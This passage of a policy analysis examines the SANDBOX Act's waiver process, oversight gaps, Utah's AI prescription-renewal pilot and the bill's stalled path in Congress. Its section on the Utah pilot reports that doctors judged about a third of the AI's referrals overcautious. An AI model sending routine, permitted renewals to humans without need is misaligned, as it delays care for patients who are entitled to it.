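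Supporters can fairly answer that the bill does not limit the number of waivers, so a company's rival could apply for the same relief. But the rival would have to know about the first waiver, and it could lose months waiting for its own. Gyauch-Lewis writes that OSTP would post every waiver in the Federal Register and let others apply to use it, but the bill requires this only for waivers the Director initiates. Extending the requirement to all waivers would remove much of the advantage of being well connected.

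The annual report to Congress is a better safeguard than Goodwin's phrase "little transparency" suggests. It must name each company that received a waiver and include "all applicant, Director, and agency materials related to the Program". A suspicious committee could compare the files of applicants that received waivers with the files of those that didn't. However, the bill does not require anyone to publish the report, and a committee allied with the president may not examine it closely.

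That makes court review important, but the bill's provisions for it are weakest where the risk of favouritism is greatest. The list of reviewable acts does not clearly cover an override on appeal, and it omits the Director's decision to proceed when an agency has not responded.

The bill's list of reviewable acts appears to leave out the Director's rulings on appeals. The Director must file a "record of the agency decision" after such a ruling, but the list covers only records submitted under the subsection on agency review, and appeals have a separate subsection. An agency that stays silent submits no record. Because the bill does not call its list exclusive, a competitor could still argue that the Director's decision is final, and therefore reviewable, under ordinary administrative law. The competitor would also have to show that the waiver injured it. Congress could settle whether these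 rulings are reviewable by adding them to the list.

### Harm to consumers

In a press release, Public Citizen says the bill offers "corporate immunity". The bill would give companies immunity from enforcement of a waived rule, but consumers could still sue, so the phrase is wrong as a description of civil liability.

The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards complains more narrowly that the bill would require little more than a notice on a website. But it would also require 72-hour incident reports, regular reports to the Director and whatever precautions the agreement contains. The coalition's criticism of the notice itself is still reasonable, because a person whom an automated system turns down for a job may never visit the developer's website, and children and some older people may not understand the warning if they find it. Nabil also objects to relying on consumer disclosures as safeguards.

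Incident reports could alert officials sooner, but the bill's wording makes it unclear what companies must report. The bill defines "risk of economic damage" narrowly, limiting it to physical harm. The reporting duty instead uses "economic damage", which the bill does not define. The ordinary meaning of that phrase would include savings lost to bad automated advice. A company would probably argue, perhaps successfully, that the narrow definition applies to both phrases.

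The bill's protections also focus much more on customers than on bystanders. The reporting duty refers to the health and safety of "a consumer", and so does the clause preserving lawsuits. A pedestrian hit by a driverless lorry might not count as a consumer, so the company might have no duty under the bill to report the crash within 72 hours. The pedestrian could presumably still sue under state negligence law, because the bill leaves other law unchanged.

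Lawsuits are a poor substitute for rules when each victim loses little or does not know what caused the loss. They work better for serious physical injuries, where the damage is visible and large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a supporter, says companies would test products under "clear safeguards and strong oversight". Whether they did would depend mainly on the agreements, and the bill sets few minimum terms for them.

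### Whether waivers would lead to better rules

R Street hopes that trial and error will improve regulation. The James Madison Institute, another supporter, compares the sandbox to clinical trials, in that waivers would show which rules protect people and which are merely obstacles.

Drug trials usually have a control group, and their investigators decide in advance what to measure. The SANDBOX Act requires neither, which weakens an otherwise attractive comparison. Companies would report on their own products. They could support their claims of benefit with studies, surveys and "quantitative measures", but would have to provide only an "assessment" of risks. If nothing went wrong, OSTP could not easily tell whether the waived rule was useless, the company was unusually careful or the test was too small.

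Nabil says the bill treats the sandbox mainly as a way to create jobs. Job creation is only one of the bill's four stated purposes, but none of them is learning which rules work. He would make that the priority and require regular evaluations with public reports, like those Britain and Singapore publish for their financial sandboxes. Agencies could then use the findings to revise their rules for every company.

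The critics disagree about the fast-track votes in Congress. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards fears that the votes would make temporary exemptions permanent based on limited information. Nabil thinks they are too infrequent and politically cumbersome to keep rules current. Americans for Tax Reform likes them because Congress could quickly remove "every dumb rule standing in the way". Kraus thinks the bill may be wrong not to favour amending rules over repealing them, since self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none.

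Supporters have a practical argument for starting with one product. The Reason Foundation cites AI medical devices, which may need FDA approval for minor adjustments even though they could improve with each new batch of patient data. The FDA could try a modified rule on a single heart-imaging device, which is politically easier than changing the rule for the whole industry. The trial would be useful if the FDA designed it as an experiment.

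#### The record of existing sandboxes

Experience elsewhere shows that sandboxes do not necessarily attract companies. At least ten American states created sandboxes for financial technology, and several had admitted nobody by late 2021. Nabil's figures for the more successful programmes are these:

| Sandbox | Firms admitted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, financial technology | More than 200 | By late 2021 |
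| United Kingdom, financial technology | More than 100 | By late 2021 |
| Utah, legal services | 31 | First year, from August 2020 |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 16 | By November 2021 |
| Arizona, financial technology | 11 | By November 2021 |

Nabil attributes Utah's result to clearer eligibility rules, broader participation and sustained contact with the regulator. This is plausible, but demand for cheap legal help may have mattered as much. London and Hong Kong are also much larger financial centres than Phoenix or Honolulu.

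Participation figures show that companies wanted to join, but not whether customers were safe or regulators wrote better rules afterwards. A lax sandbox might attract more firms than a careful one. The Reason Foundation concedes that public reports rarely follow companies' long-term success. Its best example is a single company, the British lender Zilch, which credits the UK sandbox with helping it through complex regulation.

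The foundation also calls sandboxes new to the federal government, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has run programmes under that name. Nabil thinks they don't deserve the name because they did too little to inform new rules. The bureau ended two of its relief programmes in 2022 under President Biden and announced their return in 2025 under President Trump. Nabil fears that Cruz's sandbox will go through the same cycle if it lacks support from both parties.

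#### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah provides a more recent test. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for AI products in any industry for one to three years. In January 2026, the office began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

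Supervision of Doctronic's AI prescription refills in Utah loosens in stages. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, explains that doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. The company will then check 10 percent of cases and later sample cases at random, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

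In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered about 9 of the 28 referrals overcautious. The state's AI office said it was not rushing to reduce that caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

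These results are encouraging but limited. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of two doctors approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. But a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had not approved it, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. The state has since begun an independent review.

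News From The States reported that Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers found potential weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. Because a doctor was checking each renewal, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Even if 250 unsupervised patients had no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

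The pilot also led to a dispute over who decides. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the programme. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the complaint. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It kept the pilot running, pointing to the doctors' reviews and saying that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It later set up a joint working group with the board.

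Utah's officials seem to be learning from the trial. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have access to a patient's existing health records before renewing a prescription, and compared this with the information doctors ordinarily have. A regulator can answer that kind of question better when a product is in use.

An agency could write similar stages into an agreement under the SANDBOX Act, but the bill does not require them. Utah can also modify or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, whereas the Director under Cruz's bill could revoke a waiver only for breach of the agreement. An agency would therefore have to include the benchmarks in the agreement from the start. The agency would also need to anticipate changes to the product. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in JAMA Health Forum that once people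 accept an AI system, its maker may be able to alter it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs to its list, including some injectables it left out for safety.

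## What has happened to the bill in Congress

The SANDBOX Act has not advanced since Cruz introduced it. It went to his own committee, Senate Commerce, on 10 September 2025. It appears never to have had a hearing of its own or a vote, and it will expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House Commerce Committee approved the ban in a 26-hour session, and Cruz said senators were discussing their own wording, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The ban resembled the "learning period" that Thierer had proposed in April, though his version could also have paused new federal rules.

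Senators cannot filibuster a budget bill of this kind, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes, but its provisions must concern federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore tied the ban to broadband money, so that states wanting certain federal funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* collected endorsements from groups including the Club for Growth and the Consumer Technology Association.

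Marsha Blackburn was harder to win over. Her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and personal likeness, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. She abandoned the deal the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz voted with the majority.

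That defeat probably explains why Cruz began with federal rules ten weeks later. A bill that left state laws alone gave governors and state legislators less to object to, and the White House had already recommended sandboxes. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up in early December.

### From introduction to standstill

At a hearing on the president's AI Action Plan on the day of the launch, OSTP Director Michael Kratsios testified in favour of sandboxes. His support suggested that the administration would use the programme if Congress created it. His opinion was hardly independent, though, since the bill would give his office the power to grant waivers.

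In October 2025, Roll Call's *Cruz ‘sandbox’ plan for AI draws support, detractors* reported that Cruz's plan was getting most of the attention among the Senate's competing AI proposals. The plan was popular with large technology companies but not with privacy and consumer advocates.

In May 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, a bill-tracking page, still listed the SANDBOX Act's referral to committee as the latest action. It showed no cosponsors among the committee's 28 members, 15 of whom were Republicans. The American Institute of Physics's tracker, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, showed no cosponsors from any party in June. PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or amendments. There is no sign of any action since.

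Cruz may not have asked other Republicans to cosponsor the bill, so its lack of cosponsors does not prove that they disliked it. His own inaction is more significant, because a committee chairman largely decides which bills come up for a vote, and he does not seem to have scheduled one on this bill in nearly fifteen months. Cruz was reported in June 2026 to be planning a committee vote on a federal AI framework, but that vote does not appear to have happened either.

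Cruz could get other AI bills through his committee with Democratic help when the subject was protecting children. At one session in 2026, the committee approved four bills by voice vote: the Kids Online Safety Act and three bills on children and AI, covering privacy, chatbots and toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz had written the substitute text of the chatbot bill with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat.

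LegisLetter listed only five organisations as lobbying on the SANDBOX Act, including AT&T, two technology trade groups and the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress Action. Meta and Microsoft, which had both endorsed Cruz's package, were not listed, but trade groups often lobby on their members' behalf.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was reportedly preparing a House companion bill, which would have let both chambers work on the same text. He does not appear to have introduced it. By June 2026 he was promoting a very different AI bill with a Democrat.

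### A sandbox in the crypto bill

The sandbox idea came closer to a Senate vote in the CLARITY Act (H.R. 3633), a bill to regulate cryptocurrencies and other digital assets. On 22 July 2026, Senate Republicans released a new version with a section on "AI innovation labs". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the labs in *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, would each set up a lab or assign the job to an existing division. Starting a year after enactment, firms they regulate could apply to run AI test projects without "unnecessary or unduly burdensome regulation or enforcement".

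Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed "AI Innovation Labs" in a separate bill on 29 July 2025, six weeks before Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. Congress.wiki's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) reproduces the text of Rounds's bill, which defines the same "AI test project" as the CLARITY section. This suggests that the section derives from his bill.

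The main differences are these:

| | SANDBOX Act | AI innovation labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Companies in any industry | Firms supervised by the six financial regulators |
| Who decides | The responsible agency, subject to OSTP override | The appropriate financial regulator |
| What the applicant must show | Benefits that outweigh the remaining risks | That the project promotes innovation and keeps safeguards for consumers, financial stability and the prevention of money laundering |
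| Relief | Waiver or modification of a named rule | An alternative way of complying, which the regulator would consider |

The lender that cannot explain its credit decisions could use either programme. However, Davis Wright Tremaine describes no appeal to OSTP and no fast-track votes in Congress for the labs. The firm does mention financial stability, which is not among the three risks agencies must weigh under Cruz's bill. This addition is significant because a bank's faulty model could endanger other banks without physically damaging anyone's property.

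The labs are fairly close to Nabil's proposal, except that he wanted the financial agencies to share one sandbox. Six separate labs could answer the same question differently.

Although the section leaves the decision with regulators, 78 organisations, including consumer groups, urged senators on 3 August to oppose the CLARITY Act because of the section, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Nearly 80 Civil Rights, Labor, Consumer, Tech Accountability Groups Oppose AI Sandbox* (2026). They said it would give broad waivers of federal "laws and regulations". If they are right, the labs could go further than the SANDBOX Act, which would not allow waivers of statutes. However, Davis Wright Tremaine refers only to relief from regulation and enforcement.

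Two days later the Consumer Federation of America (2026) sent Senate leaders its own letter, objecting that firms could obtain exemptions "merely by averring" that they were small businesses testing something innovative. It also argued that a programme reserved for small firms would reward them for staying small. The second objection would not apply to the SANDBOX Act, which has no size limit.

The federation also called the section another attempt to preempt state AI laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's account does not support this. The preemption the firm describes concerns registered crypto businesses, and the firm says the bill would preserve private lawsuits and state enforcement against fraud. The federation's worry about untested products handling people's savings is better founded. Its opposition suggests that removing OSTP's override from Cruz's bill would not be enough to win over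 consumer groups, since many object to the waivers themselves.

The crypto bill then stalled. On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to limit debate on whether to take it up, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that a few Republicans joined Democrats in opposing the motion. The vote is poor evidence of what senators think about AI sandboxes, because the bill faced bigger obstacles. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine had named its ethics rules for officials who issue digital assets as one of the largest.

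### From waivers to testing

While Cruz's bill was pending, policymakers in Washington shifted their attention from old rules that might obstruct AI to the dangers of the most powerful models. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit such models for voluntary government review before release. About two weeks later, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request.

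OSTP, the office that Cruz wanted to put in charge of relaxing rules for AI companies, took part in the discussions over GPT-5.6 and helped to hold back its release. It could do both jobs, since a waiver for a driverless lorry has little to do with the release of a powerful language model. Still, the episode weakened the impression that federal AI policy was simply to leave companies alone.

It also gave Democrats a new reason to distrust White House discretion. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". The SANDBOX Act has more procedure than the June interventions did, but it would also let the White House decide one company at a time.

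That month, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling made the override somewhat less important at the FTC, because a White House that wanted the commission to approve a waiver would now have a more direct means of pressure than an appeal to OSTP. The commission's right to review applications is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looked when Cruz introduced the bill.

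Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two independent audits a year and report critical incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, the act would also preempt state laws specifically about developing AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Lau and colleagues don't mention a sandbox in their summary of the draft.

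That outline does not conflict with the SANDBOX Act. Congress could require audits of the largest developers and also let a hospital or trucking company seek relief from an old rule. The two bills compete mainly for time and votes. The draft had a Democratic co-author from the start and, unlike Cruz's bill, offered industry some relief from state laws.

Senate negotiators were working on a draft about powerful AI models in September, and Cruz blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She wanted the federal government to have a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing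 role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Testing and sandboxes could in principle go together, since both let officials watch a product before it spreads widely. But companies would enter Cruz's sandbox to escape a rule, and a testing requirement would add one. Opponents still took the bill seriously. The Center for American Progress published its report against it on 22 September, more than a year after the bill's launch.

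### The end of the 119th Congress

Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. If Congress does not pass S. 2750 before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill expires, and Cruz would have to reintroduce it under a new number. The same deadline applies to the CLARITY Act.

Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026) shows that Cruz was still chairman on 4 December 2026, when Cantwell wrote to him about a different matter. He could in theory call a committee vote in the remaining weeks. The bill would still need to pass the full Senate and the House, so its only realistic chance this year is to be added to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway. There is no sign that anyone is attempting this.

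Democrats will control both chambers in January. In the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), Chuck Schumer put his party's Senate majority at 56 seats. That leaves 44 Republicans, so even if all of them supported a new version of the bill, Cruz would need 16 Democrats to overcome a filibuster, up from seven in the current Senate, which has 53 Republicans.

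Many Democrats also plan to spend the next two years investigating the administration. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have announced, with ties between the White House and industry as one category. Lawmakers investigating those ties are unlikely to give the White House a new power to excuse individual companies from rules. Democrats will also have trouble enacting their own AI laws, because Trump can veto them. A sandbox might therefore return as part of a compromise, probably with the regulators making the decisions.

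Cantwell is most likely to chair the Commerce Committee next. The law firm Jenner & Block explains in *Democrats Flip the Senate* that seniority usually matters most in choosing Senate chairs, although party rules and a vote of the majority's members also matter. Schumer named no committee chairs in his 3 December announcement. If Cantwell becomes chair, she will decide whether a reintroduced SANDBOX Act gets the committee vote that Cruz never gave it.
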